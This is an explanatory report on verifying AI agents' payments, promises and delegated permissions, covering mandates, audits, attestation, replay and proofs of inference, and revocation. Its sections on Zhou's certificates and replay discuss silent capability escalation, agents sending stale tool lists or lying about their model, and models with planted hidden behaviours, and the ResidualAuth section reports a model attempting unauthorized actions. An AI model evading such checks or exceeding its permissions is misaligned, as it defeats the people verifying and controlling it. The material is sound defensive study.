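Verifiable Intent uses selective disclosure too. The merchant sees whether the permission is valid, the card issuer sees the full transaction history, and whoever handles a dispute sees whether the purchase was within the limits, as the $2,900 fare was. The name "Verifiable Intent" is somewhat misleading, because the second layer records the limits the researcher signed, which may not be everything she intended.

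### Recording the seller's terms

Mandates record what the buyer permitted, but a dispute may also depend on what the seller offered. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (June 2026) presents a standard for recording the offer. The association runs the standard with a company called Integra Ledger, and has an interest in it because the association arbitrates disputes for a living.

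The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires the airline only to publish one file, at a fixed address on its website, with a link to its terms. If the airline also publishes a hash of the terms, the agent checks the terms against it before paying. The hash is recorded with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.

Under the Legal Context Protocol, an agent accepts terms rather than giving consent, and there is no entry for each clause as there is in ACAP. At the lowest level, the agent accepts the terms by buying. At a higher level, it signs them after checking them against a policy set by its principal, such as "ask me before accepting a non-refundable fare". *Level 3* recommends human review above a certain value, but leaves this to the buyer. PYMNTS, a trade publication, wrongly reported that the protocol itself halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person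 signs off, since the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that never blocks a deal.

*Level 3* also goes too far in claiming that nobody can repudiate a signature on terms with a matching hash. Someone may have stolen the key, or the agent may have had no authority to accept those terms.

### What is in use

| Stage | System |
|---|---|
| Live | ChatGPT Wallet, in which the user approves every purchase |
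| Piloted, according to a vendor | A Santander payment with Verifiable Intent |
| Published, with sample code | AP2, Verifiable Intent and the Legal Context Protocol |
| Announced | Verifiable Intent as part of Mastercard's system for agent payments |

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. The wallet shows that agents can pay shops while a person approves each purchase, but it isn't evidence that anyone uses AP2's open mandates.

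There is little evidence of agents making purchases without a person involved. ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*, a vendor's blog post, describes a Santander pilot in March 2026 in which an agent's payment cleared through Mastercard's network with no human taking part at the time. That account needs confirmation from Santander or Mastercard. According to The Paypers, Mastercard planned to build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay system within months of the March launch. Google and IBM contribute to the Legal Context Protocol, but this doesn't show that they use it.

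### What the records settle about the $2,900 fare

Suppose the researcher was away when her agent bought the fare, and that everyone involved used all the records described above.

| Question | Answer from the records |
|---|---|
| Did she allow the agent to spend up to $3,000 with this airline? | Yes, in the open mandates |
| Did her agent choose this fare? | Yes, it signed the closed mandates |
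| Was the price within the limit? | Yes |
| Was the fare non-refundable when the agent bought it? | Yes, the hash matches those terms |
| Did she know that it was non-refundable? | Unknown |
| Would she have accepted a non-refundable fare? | Unknown |

Given these answers, the airline can't change its terms afterwards, and the researcher can't claim that the limit was $2,000. But the answers don't show whether this purchase was what she intended.

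She may have told the agent that she might need to cancel. The agent drafts the mandate from their conversation, and AP2 does not specify how it should do this. If the agent omitted refunds, she approved a mandate that didn't require a refundable fare, and every later check still passed. The signatures would also look the same if someone had manipulated the agent into choosing this fare. The word "trip" is ambiguous too, because if she meant it to include a hotel, the fare leaves only $100 for the hotel.

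If she had been present, much would depend on what the screen showed. AP2's sample offer for a pair of shoes includes "30-day returns", so the hash in a mandate can cover refund terms. But the confirmation screen in another AP2 sample, for a $150 rabbit, shows the name, quantity and price and nothing about returns. AP2's designers write that verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw, but this holds only if the trusted surface displays everything it signs.

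AP2 lets developers define new limits, such as "refundable fares only". An airline that didn't recognise the limit would have to treat the check as failed, and could ask the researcher to approve the fare herself. Such a limit would solve this dispute if she or her agent had thought of refunds beforehand, but no list of limits can cover everything. A legal alert on Mondaq gives the example of a ticket with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every stated condition, but the passenger will probably miss the second flight.

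### Who bears the loss under US law

The researcher can't easily escape the contract by arguing that no human agreed to it, because section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets electronic agents form contracts without human review. But that section doesn't settle whether her agent had authority to accept this particular fare. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* notes that ordinary contract law still governs authority, and that no binding ruling yet establishes whether an agent that merely buys under published terms has accepted them for its principal. Consumer-protection law can also override otherwise valid terms.

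Her position against her bank depends on how she paid, as the alert on Mondaq explains:

- **From a bank account:** Regulation E presumes that she authorized the payment if she gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent did something she hadn't intended. The bank is generally not responsible unless she had told it that she had withdrawn the agent's permission, or it broke its own security procedures.
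- **By credit card:** Regulation Z treats the payment as authorized if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. She can still dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If she wins, the airline usually bears the loss, not the card issuer.
- **By wire or commercial payment order:** Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code would apply if, for example, the laboratory's agent bought extra GPU-hours by wire. The laboratory generally has to pay, even for an unauthorized order, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

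If the researcher used a credit card, her claim looks weak because the airline is still offering the seat it sold. The signed offer and the hash of the terms would help the airline show this. But according to the alert, buyers who regret an agent's choice may report a delivery problem instead, and shops with many such disputes risk penalties from their payment processors. So the airline has a reason to make its refund terms clear before the agent pays.

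She could also blame the company that provides the agent. US statutes don't settle that dispute, so courts would have to apply common-law principles case by case, based on what she said, what the agent understood and what records exist. If she had asked only for a trip under $3,000, the mandate would help the provider. A message saying "I might have to cancel" would help her, but the provider may hold the only copy of the conversation.

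Card networks have started to require such records. According to the alert, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate each user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user allowed, and keep the records. Mandates seem well suited to meeting these requirements. Following the rules will probably protect a provider from the network's fines, but not from a claim by the researcher that the agent exceeded its authority. A valid mandate is therefore evidence in a dispute, but it doesn't automatically determine who pays.

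Wagman argues that no rule yet allocates the loss when an agent stays within its budget but misjudges what its user wants. One option she suggests is to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For the $2,900 fare, that was probably the agent's provider, because its software could have asked "Do you need to be able to cancel?" in a few seconds. Wagman doubts that the companies writing the payment protocols will set such a rule, since each would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

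Legislation may at least improve the evidence. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorized to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user gave an agent authority. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable trail across all the companies involved, from the user's request to the final purchase.

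## Checking whether a commitment was kept

Signed records can settle what somebody promised, but whether they kept the promise is a separate matter. How hard it is to find out depends mostly on who can see the act in question. Suppose the laboratory has made four promises to the hospital:

| Promise | Who can see whether the laboratory keeps it |
|---|---|
| Pay a monthly fee on the shared ledger | All three agents |
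| Send at most 1,000 queries a day | The hospital, because its server receives the queries |
| Delete the results after the study, and share no patient rows | Only the laboratory |
| Use the model it named, which understood the clauses | Possibly nobody |

The laboratory itself may be unsure about the last one. It probably rents its model from a provider, and as Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT*, a provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model.

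### Meters and deposits

If the fee is a transfer on the ledger, it needs no further checking, because the ledger entry is the payment and everyone can see whether it is there.

The hospital's server can enforce the query limit by counting queries and refusing the 1,001st. This is *metering*, and it works well because the hospital doesn't have to believe anything the laboratory says. Zhang's logging system, which controls an agent on its user's own computer, includes such a meter. It counts 0 units for reading, 10 for creating something, 15 for changing something, and 25 for running a program, plus further units based on the size of the output. The system adds the units the agent has used to those reserved for actions that await a person's approval, and refuses any action that would take the total over the limit. Under the same rule, a laboratory that has used 25 of its 40 GPU-hours and reserved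 another 10 could start a job that needs 5 GPU-hours but not one that needs 6.

A meter counts acts but doesn't show who is behind them or what they are for. The laboratory could get another 1,000 queries a day through the contractor's agent, unless the hospital counts delegated queries against the laboratory's limit. A meter's owner may also cheat. The company that runs the GPU pool charges by the hour, so its customers should keep their own counts and compare them with the company's.

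In *escrow*, a neutral party or a smart contract holds money until some condition is met. If the laboratory pays a year's fees into escrow, it can no longer fail to pay. Escrow is less useful for the other promises, because it can penalize a breach but can't show that one occurred. A smart contract that returns the deposit "when the results are gone" would have to rely on the laboratory's own report that they are gone.

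### Random audits

The hospital could hire an auditor to look at the laboratory's logs, but it would need the laboratory's agreement, preferably before handing over any data. Reid and colleagues call this situation federated governance, in which organisations accept common rules but none controls the whole system.

An auditor rarely has time to read a whole log. If a share b of the logged actions breaks the promise and the auditor checks n actions at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

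1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

If 1% of actions breach the commitment, 100 checks have about a 63% chance of finding at least one breach, and 299 checks have about a 95% chance. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If a penalty deters the laboratory only when the chance of detection is above one half, as in the earlier calculation with a penalty of 4, 69 checks are enough.

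Rare breaches are much harder to find. If only one action in 1,000 breaks the promise, the auditor needs 2,995 checks for the same 95% chance of finding a breach. If the laboratory sells the patient rows once, and that sale is one of 10,000 logged actions, the auditor has only a 3% chance of finding it with 299 checks. The auditor also has to recognise a breach. At the 1% rate, an auditor who misses half of the breaches in a sample of 299 has a 78% chance of finding one, instead of 95%.

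All of this assumes that the breaches are in the log. Suppose the laboratory performs 10,000 actions, of which 100 are breaches, and leaves 90 of the breaches out of the log. The breach rate in the log falls to about 0.1%, and 299 checks find a breach only 26% of the time. If the laboratory leaves out all 100, b is zero and the auditor can't find a breach even by reading every entry.

To find unlogged acts, the auditor has to compare the log with a record that the laboratory doesn't control, such as the hospital's count of the rows it sent. This works better for GPU-hours than for data, because an hour can be used only once, while the laboratory can account for every row and still have given a copy to someone else.

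### Deletion, sharing and marked records

Deletion is hard to prove because it is a claim about every place where a copy could be. The laboratory can prove that it still has the results by answering a question about them, but no answer could prove that it doesn't have them. It can delete a file while the auditor watches, but there may be another copy in a backup, in an agent's memory or on an employee's phone. An auditor who searches 50 computers could still miss a copy on another one. A promise not to share the results has the same problem, and the copy may also be with a company the hospital has never heard of.

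The hospital can at least improve its chances of noticing a leak by marking the records. Suppose it adds 20 invented patients to the 4,980 real ones that it sends to the laboratory, and a different 20 to the contractor's copy. If 500 rows chosen at random from the laboratory's copy later turn up at a data broker, there is about an 88% chance that they include at least one invented patient, from which the hospital can identify the copy that leaked.

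Finding marked rows in leaked data doesn't show who leaked it, because the hospital also has that marked version and could have planted the rows itself. If the laboratory and the contractor compare their copies, they can find the rows that differ and remove them. The marks also disappear when someone turns the rows into statistics. The hospital also has to find the leaked data, and an insurer that uses the rows to set its prices may never show them to anyone.

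It is often better to change the promise so that there is less to check. If the patient rows stay on the hospital's server and the laboratory's agent sends its analysis there, the laboratory receives only counts and has no rows to delete or sell. The hospital then needs to check only what passes through its own server. The laboratory could still share the counts, but those are usually less sensitive.

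### Trusted hardware

If the data has to leave the hospital, trusted hardware can restrict what happens to it. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip then vouches for the program with an attestation:

1. The laboratory loads the analysis program into the protected area, and the chip computes its hash.
2. The hospital sends a random number, so that the laboratory can't reuse an old attestation.
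3. The chip signs the hash and the number with a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has inspected.
5. If both are right, it sends the key that decrypts the patient rows.

If the program releases only counts and erases the key at the end, any remaining encrypted copies of the rows are useless. This is probably the closest the hospital can get to proof of deletion, but it doesn't cover the counts or any rows the laboratory received another way. The attestation shows only which program ran, so a mistake in the program could still let patient data out. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to break the protection of such chips, especially when they have physical access to the machine.

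*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) lists products from Intel, Arm and NVIDIA that support attestation, including NVIDIA's H100 AI chip. But according to this preprint from March, most companies that rent out language models don't offer it. Attestation should take much less computation than the mathematical proofs described below, because the chip runs the model once and signs a short statement. The main drawback is that the provider has to run its service on hardware that supports it.

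### Zhou's certificates and ledger

An attested agent can still acquire a new tool without anybody noticing. Zhou, of Genupixel Technology, calls this "silent capability escalation" and proposes a system of certificates, replay and a ledger to address this and related problems.

A *certificate* is a credential that names the agent's model and contains a hash of its complete tool list, including each tool's version, code and permissions. Suppose the laboratory's agent has one tool for querying the dataset and one for statistics, and somebody adds an e-mail tool. An ordinary access token would still work, but under Zhou's system the hash of the tool list no longer matches the certificate, so the hospital's server refuses access until an authorised person or organisation approves the new list. A new conversation or a new memory doesn't change the hash.

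When the laboratory's agent delegates to the contractor's agent, the contractor's certificate can't allow more sensitive access, other models or a higher rate of requests. Each delegation also lowers the number of further delegations allowed, so the chain has to end.

The certificate has two weak points. If a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only its public description, so the maker can change the code without changing the hash. The check also needs an accurate list of the agent's current tools. If the agent supplies that list, a dishonest agent can send an old one, just as it can send an old configuration fingerprint under ACAP. The method is more convincing if every tool call passes through a gateway that someone else controls. Zhou built a small gateway of this kind for MCP.

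The *ledger* is a hash chain of the exchanges between agents. Each entry contains the agents' identities, the model settings, and hashes of their certificates, the input and the output, and both agents sign it. In a dispute, the agents reveal the text and an investigator compares it with the hashes. One organisation keeps the ledger, and Zhou assumes that it doesn't leave out or reorder entries. A transparency log would reduce the need for that assumption.

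Zhou tested a prototype on a team of five research agents that used Claude models. In 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls, the system raised no false alarms, and it added about 10 milliseconds to runs that took a minute. It also caught all seven attacks that Zhou staged, five through the certificates, one through the ledger and one through replay. Zhou judged that OAuth and OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for activity logs, would have caught none of them.

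The tests show that the parts work together with little overhead. They are weaker evidence about real attackers, because Zhou designed both the attacks and the checks. In one attack, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 while the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system detected the mismatch. An agent that lied about its model would presumably have passed that check, which is why Zhou's system also needs replay. The 10 milliseconds appear to cover only the records, since a replay runs the whole model again.

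### Replaying a model's answers

In a *replay*, a verifier gives the declared model the recorded input and settings and compares the new output with the recorded one. The agent passes if the two outputs are similar enough. The sender has signed a hash of the input, so the agent can't later substitute an easier question.

This requires a model that gives nearly the same answer each time. The verifier in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) takes the provider's finished answer and checks it against the tokens (the pieces of words that a model writes one at a time) that the model would choose at each position, given the provider's earlier tokens and the same random seed. One deviation therefore doesn't affect the next comparison. Zhou cites *DiFR* for the claim that regenerated answers are more than 98% identical, counted in tokens, but *DiFR* didn't measure that. When a model regenerates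 an answer freely, the first different token can change everything after it. If each token matched with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, a 300-token answer would come out unchanged only 0.2% of the time.

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. GPUs round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times without random sampling and produced 80 different outputs.

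Zhou's own measurements point the same way. Nine models from seven providers answered the same prompts repeatedly, with randomness turned off as far as the settings allowed. The main measure was the share of character positions at which two answers agree:

| Model | Average match with its own answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
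| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The average was 0.538, compared with 0.114 for answers from different models. Zhou describes a design with 100 prompts and ten repetitions, which would need 9,000 calls, but the preprint reports 5,400. Part of the variation comes from the measure. "There were 42 patients" and "There are 42 patients" agree at only 27% of character positions, because everything after the changed word moves by one character.

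The thresholds are also a problem. Zhou suggests that prose should pass if the match is at least 0.10, but answers from two different models match at 0.114 on average, so many substitutes would pass. The staged-attack test used 0.85, which only one of the nine models reaches on average. At 0.146, the best single threshold Zhou found for this measure, the share of substitutes that pass and the share of honest answers that fail add up to 43 percentage points. If only 2% of substitutes pass, as Zhou assumes elsewhere, about 41% of honest answers fail. An honest model with that failure rate would pass ten checks in a row about once in 200 attempts.

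In another experiment, Zhou planted hidden behaviours in three small open models and detected the altered versions about 99% of the time with ten prompts. These were easy cases, because the altered models' answers matched the originals at only 0.057, less than answers from unrelated models do. Zhou leaves subtler alterations for later work.

Zhou also proves that if an altered model passes n checks on randomly chosen prompts, then with 99% confidence it would fail on at most a fraction 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of all such prompts, or about 9% after 50 checks and 2.3% after 200. This bound is the audit formula solved for b, and it has the same limits. A model that misbehaves only when someone mentions a certain insurer will probably pass, and the bound doesn't apply to conversations that nobody recorded.

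A second theorem is about chains of agents. If nobody can verify the contractor's model, a perfect replay of the laboratory's agent shows only that the agent correctly processed what the contractor sent.

Karvonen and colleagues offer a better comparison method, Token-DiFR, which measures at each position how much higher the verifier's model scores its own choice than the provider's token. Harmless rounding differences produce smaller gaps than a different model does. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4 bits. It requires no extra work from the provider, but the verifier needs the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so it suits open models best. In one of two models tested, it had difficulty detecting a small change in the randomness setting when the provider and verifier might use different GPUs.

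Full verification also takes less computing than Zhou expects. Zhou argues that it takes at least as much as the original work, so at most half of all computing could be useful. But a verifier that already has the finished answer can process many tokens at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times faster than writing them. If checking takes a quarter as much computing as writing, 80% of the computing is still useful.

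A provider that controls its hardware can also make its model exactly reproducible. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 chips in which every output was bit-for-bit identical. The model's internal scores differed very slightly between an H100 and an older A100, so the verifier needs the same type of chip as the provider.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a verifier check that a statement is true without seeing the secret data behind it. To use one with a language model, the provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights. With each answer, it then sends a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the answer from the given prompt. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights or trust a chip.

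Until recently, this took too much computation to be practical. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove each pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take over 18 days to prove. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models. Some systems remain slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (September 2026), a proof for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on ordinary processors.

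Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes. The other is Sable, by Solberg (2026) of MoonMath.ai, whose paper has the same name. Both are research prototypes that their makers tested on real models:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
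|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
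| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The costs aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different GPUs and measured against different software. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. That would be affordable for an important decision but expensive if two agents had to prove every message.

Sable reveals some information about the computation, so it isn't a zero-knowledge proof. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would give away a model's secret weights, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists other limits: it handles at most 1,024 tokens, it doesn't cover random sampling, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Solberg adds that a standard FlashProve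 proof checks a single token. An optional setting checks a whole answer, but by a looser criterion. Sable covers every token, random sampling and where the answer stops.

Both systems prove what a whole-number version of the model does, because the usual arithmetic doesn't give exactly repeatable results. The provider would have to serve that version to its customers. When both versions always choose the most likely next token, Sable's version chooses the same one as the ordinary model 86.3% of the time. On two standard tests, though, Sable's versions of other models scored within 2 percentage points of the ordinary ones.

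FlashProve's fingerprint works for about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a design for commercial services that should remove this limit by applying a new mask to the weights in each proof. But neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

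Some proofs take less time but establish less. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) records a fingerprint of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. It then reveals the values along one path through the network. This is a spot check, so it gives less certainty than a full proof. Zhou's proof takes 174 milliseconds for an answer of about 1,000 characters, but it shows only that two texts are similar. Whoever checks the proof must still trust that someone produced the second text with the right model.

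Even a full proof doesn't show that a model understood a clause. If the laboratory's agent marks share-2 as "understood", the proof shows only that the named model wrote that word. The hospital could learn more by testing the same model, with the same instructions, on a range of cases, such as whether it may send rows to the contractor's insurer. If the model answers all of 299 randomly chosen cases correctly, the hospital can be 95% confident that it gets at most about 1% of such cases wrong. Proofs could then show that the same model also made the later decisions.

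## Which permissions survive when a grant is withdrawn

When the hospital withdraws its grant to the laboratory, the laboratory's agent loses access to the patient data. The contractor's agent may lose access too, depending on where its permission came from.

It helps to draw each agent as a point and each grant as an arrow from the giver to the receiver:

```
hospital → laboratory → contractor
```

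This is a *delegation graph*. The hospital is its *root*, because no other agent gave it access. Every other agent has access if a chain of arrows leads to it from the root. Each right needs its own graph, since the laboratory might pass on the right to count patients but not the right to export their rows.

### Making each arrow verifiable

OAuth is designed for a single delegation. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, finds no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable record of a whole chain of delegations. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let an agent reuse its user's token or give it a key with very broad rights. If the contractor's agent used the laboratory's token, the hospital's server couldn't distinguish it from the laboratory's agent.

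South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed an extension of OAuth to fix this. Under *authenticated delegation*, a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and that this person gave it the permissions it needs. The agent presents three tokens:

- **User's ID token:** identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
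- **Agent-ID token:** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- **Delegation token:** links the other two and sets the limits of the permission. The person signs it, and it should include an expiry time or an address where services can check for a revocation.

People will want to set those limits in plain language, but phrases such as "sensitive data" are too vague for software to enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the instruction into formal rules for the person to review. They prefer rules about resources, such as "may read the diagnosis table", to rules about tasks, such as "may do research", which have no definite meaning. If somebody tricks the laboratory's agent, a rule about resources still keeps it out of the other tables.

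### Tokens that holders can only narrow

The laboratory's agent may want to give the contractor's agent less access than it has itself, without asking the hospital for a new token each time. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token for this. It relies on a keyed hash, H. If K is a key that only the hospital's server knows, it works like this:

1. The server picks a random identifier and computes s₀ = H(K, identifier). It gives the identifier and s₀ to the laboratory's agent.
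2. The laboratory's agent adds the restriction "count only" and computes s₁ = H(s₀, "count only"). It gives the contractor's agent the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The contractor's agent sends these with its query. The server starts from K, recomputes both hashes and compares the result with s₁.
4. If they match, the server checks that the query satisfies every restriction.

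The contractor's agent can add a restriction, such as "until Friday", by using s₁ as the next key. It can't remove "count only", because that would require s₀, which nobody can compute from s₁.

Checking such a token requires K, so only the hospital's server can do it. Biscuit, a newer design, uses public-key signatures, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check a token. The holder narrows the token by adding a block of restrictions. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit tutorial* explains that these later blocks can't contain the kind of fact that defines the token's basic rights, so they can't add rights. Biscuit is available as working software and is now an Eclipse Foundation project.

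Neither design makes revocation automatic. Biscuit tokens can expire, but revoking one earlier requires a record kept outside the token, according to Biscuit's documentation. Birgisson and colleagues list several options, including tokens that last only seconds, revocation lists, and a restriction that requires fresh confirmation from a revocation service.

If the hospital's server rejects the identifier in the laboratory's token, it also rejects every token derived from that token. A token that the hospital gave the contractor directly has a different identifier, so it still works. But if the contractor had already used the laboratory's token to make one for a statistician's agent, that agent would lose access even though the contractor still had it. To restore the agent's access, the contractor would have to make it a new token from the one the hospital issued directly.

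### Three rules for withdrawing a grant

Suppose the hospital may also have given the contractor a grant of its own, perhaps for an earlier project. When it withdraws its grant to the laboratory, a system could apply any of three rules to the contractor:

| Rule | Contractor has only the laboratory's grant | Contractor also has the hospital's own grant |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel that grant and leave all later ones standing | Keeps access | Keeps access |
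| Cancel that grant and everything downstream of it | Loses access | Loses access |
| Cancel access for every agent that no chain of grants now connects to the hospital | Loses access | Keeps access |

Under the first rule, the laboratory keeps its permission even after the grant it came from is withdrawn. The second rule, a *cascade*, stops an agent that the hospital has separately approved. Only the third rule gives a sensible result in both cases.

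The third rule still leaves open whether to keep or delete the laboratory's grant to the contractor. If the system keeps the grant as inactive and the hospital restores the laboratory's access on Friday, the contractor's access returns too. If the system deletes the grant, the laboratory has to grant the contractor access again. Deletion seems safer for patient data, because the hospital may have restored the laboratory's access without thinking about the contractor.

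A cascade can be the right choice if designers keep separate approvals apart. Ardur's *revocation v0.1*, a small project's specification, assigns every grant to exactly one "mission". Revoking the mission ends all its grants without the verifier having to list them. A grant the hospital had made to the contractor under another mission would survive.

### Two worlds with the same access today

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, a preprint from September, worked out what a system has to remember to apply the third rule correctly. Their main example, with the hospital's agents in place of theirs, compares two worlds:

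```
World A:  hospital → laboratory → contractor

World B:  hospital → laboratory → contractor
          hospital → contractor
```

Today the laboratory and the contractor have access in both worlds, and even a full table of who can reach whom along the arrows is the same. But if the hospital withdraws its grant to the laboratory, the contractor's agent must stop in World A and may continue in World B. A system that has stored only who has access now can't distinguish the two worlds, so it needs a record of who granted what to whom.

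Let h be the history so far, and let ρ(h) be the set of future sequences of grants, revocations and uses in which every step would be valid. Choi and colleagues call ρ(h) the *residual authorization state*. A system can treat two histories as the same only if they have the same ρ. Otherwise some future sequence is valid after one history but not the other, and the system will judge that sequence incorrectly in one of the two cases.

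They prove that with N agents besides the root, at least

2^(N(N−1)/2)

different residual states can share the same reachability. That is 2 for the hospital example, 64 for N = 4 and about 35 trillion for N = 10.

The proof is short. For N = 4, call the hospital 0 and the other agents 1 to 4:

1. Build the chain 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4. Each agent can now reach all the later ones.
2. Six shortcuts are possible: 0 → 2, 0 → 3, 0 → 4, 1 → 3, 1 → 4 and 2 → 4. Adding any of them leaves reachability unchanged. Each may be present or absent, which gives 2⁶ = 64 graphs.
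3. To find out whether a particular shortcut exists, say 1 → 4, revoke all other arrows into agent 4, then let agent 4 try to use its permission. It succeeds only if 1 → 4 exists.

Any two of the 64 graphs differ in at least one shortcut, so one of these tests has a different correct result for each. A system that stored the same thing for both graphs would fail that test for one of them.

The same approach shows how much memory a system needs in the worst case:

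| Rules | Memory for one right | With 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can revoke a grant | About N bits | 100 bits |
| Grants are revocable | About N² bits | 10,000 bits |
| Grants are revocable, but each agent can have only one source | Roughly N log₂ N bits | 660 bits |

If nobody can revoke access, a list of who has it is enough. Once revocation is possible, the system may also need to record who granted access to whom, which can take one bit for every possible grant. Storage is rarely a problem, since 10,000 bits is only 1,250 bytes, about as much as a long paragraph of text. The danger is that a designer, or a language model summarising its own history, will keep the list of who has access and discard the record of who granted it.

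Limiting each agent to one source saves memory by ruling out World B. The contractor couldn't hold the laboratory's grant and the hospital's at the same time, so it would have no second permission if its grant were withdrawn.

Choi and colleagues also prove a limit for systems that are allowed some mistakes. Suppose m shortcuts are each equally likely to be present or absent, and the system retains b bits of information about them. When someone later asks about one shortcut at random, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

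h⁻¹(1 − b/m), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and h⁻¹ gives the value of p between 0 and ½. A system that retains half of the information will be wrong at least 11% of the time. More reasoning can't get around this limit, but looking at the ledger again can.

### How language models did

These theorems apply to any system that tracks permissions. Choi and colleagues tested language models on pairs of invented cases based on the two worlds. In the main tests, both cases in a pair had the same current permissions, later revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly, so always answering "deny" would score zero and random guessing would score about 25%.

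| What the model received | Model | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short extract of the events | Four open-weight models | 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 |
| Short extract and a placebo decision | The same four | 0 of 16 each |
| Short extract and a trusted decision | The same four | 16, 16, 16 and 15 of 16 |
| Short extract of the events | GPT-5.6 | 0 of 32 |
| Full history | GPT-5.6 | 30 of 32 |

The open-weight models were Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4. The trusted decision was the correct answer, taken from the ledger, so the models' high scores show only that they can pass on an answer. The placebo decision came from software that did not read the ledger, which rules out the possibility that merely receiving a decision helped.

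In all 32 pairs, the two extracts were identical because they left out the fact that decided the case, so no model could have done better than guess. GPT-5.6's zero therefore isn't evidence of poor reasoning either. With the full history, it usually worked out the answer by itself.

Another test is closer to how agents work over long periods. Qwen and Gemma read the events in eight batches and updated a limited memory after each. They then learned of a new revocation and had to decide whether an agent still had access. For comparison, they also answered from the full history and from an exact ledger:

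| Source of information | Qwen, pairs correct of 96 | Gemma, pairs correct of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ledger | 94 | 88 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| The model's own memory | 57 | 61 |

The exact ledger always fitted within the memory limit, so the models had enough room. Choi and colleagues checked the memories separately by having ordinary software answer from them. Many of Qwen's memories failed this check. In cases with expiring grants, 30 of Gemma's 32 pairs of memories passed, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. A model can therefore fail either to record the right facts or to use them. The models were warned that their memories might have gaps but told that the ledger was complete, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

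The last test showed what happens when the model is wrong. Qwen was given 128 cases in which the software carried out whatever the model proposed, and another 128 in which an enforced gate checked each proposal against the ledger. Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set. All eight took effect without the gate, and none did with it.

A gate with an accurate ledger blocks unauthorized actions by definition, so this test mainly confirms that the software worked. The gate didn't improve the model's judgement. Qwen got no pair right in either run, and it apparently took few of the actions it was allowed to take. Even so, the hospital's data server should decide from its own ledger, and nothing should depend on what the laboratory's agent remembers about its permissions.

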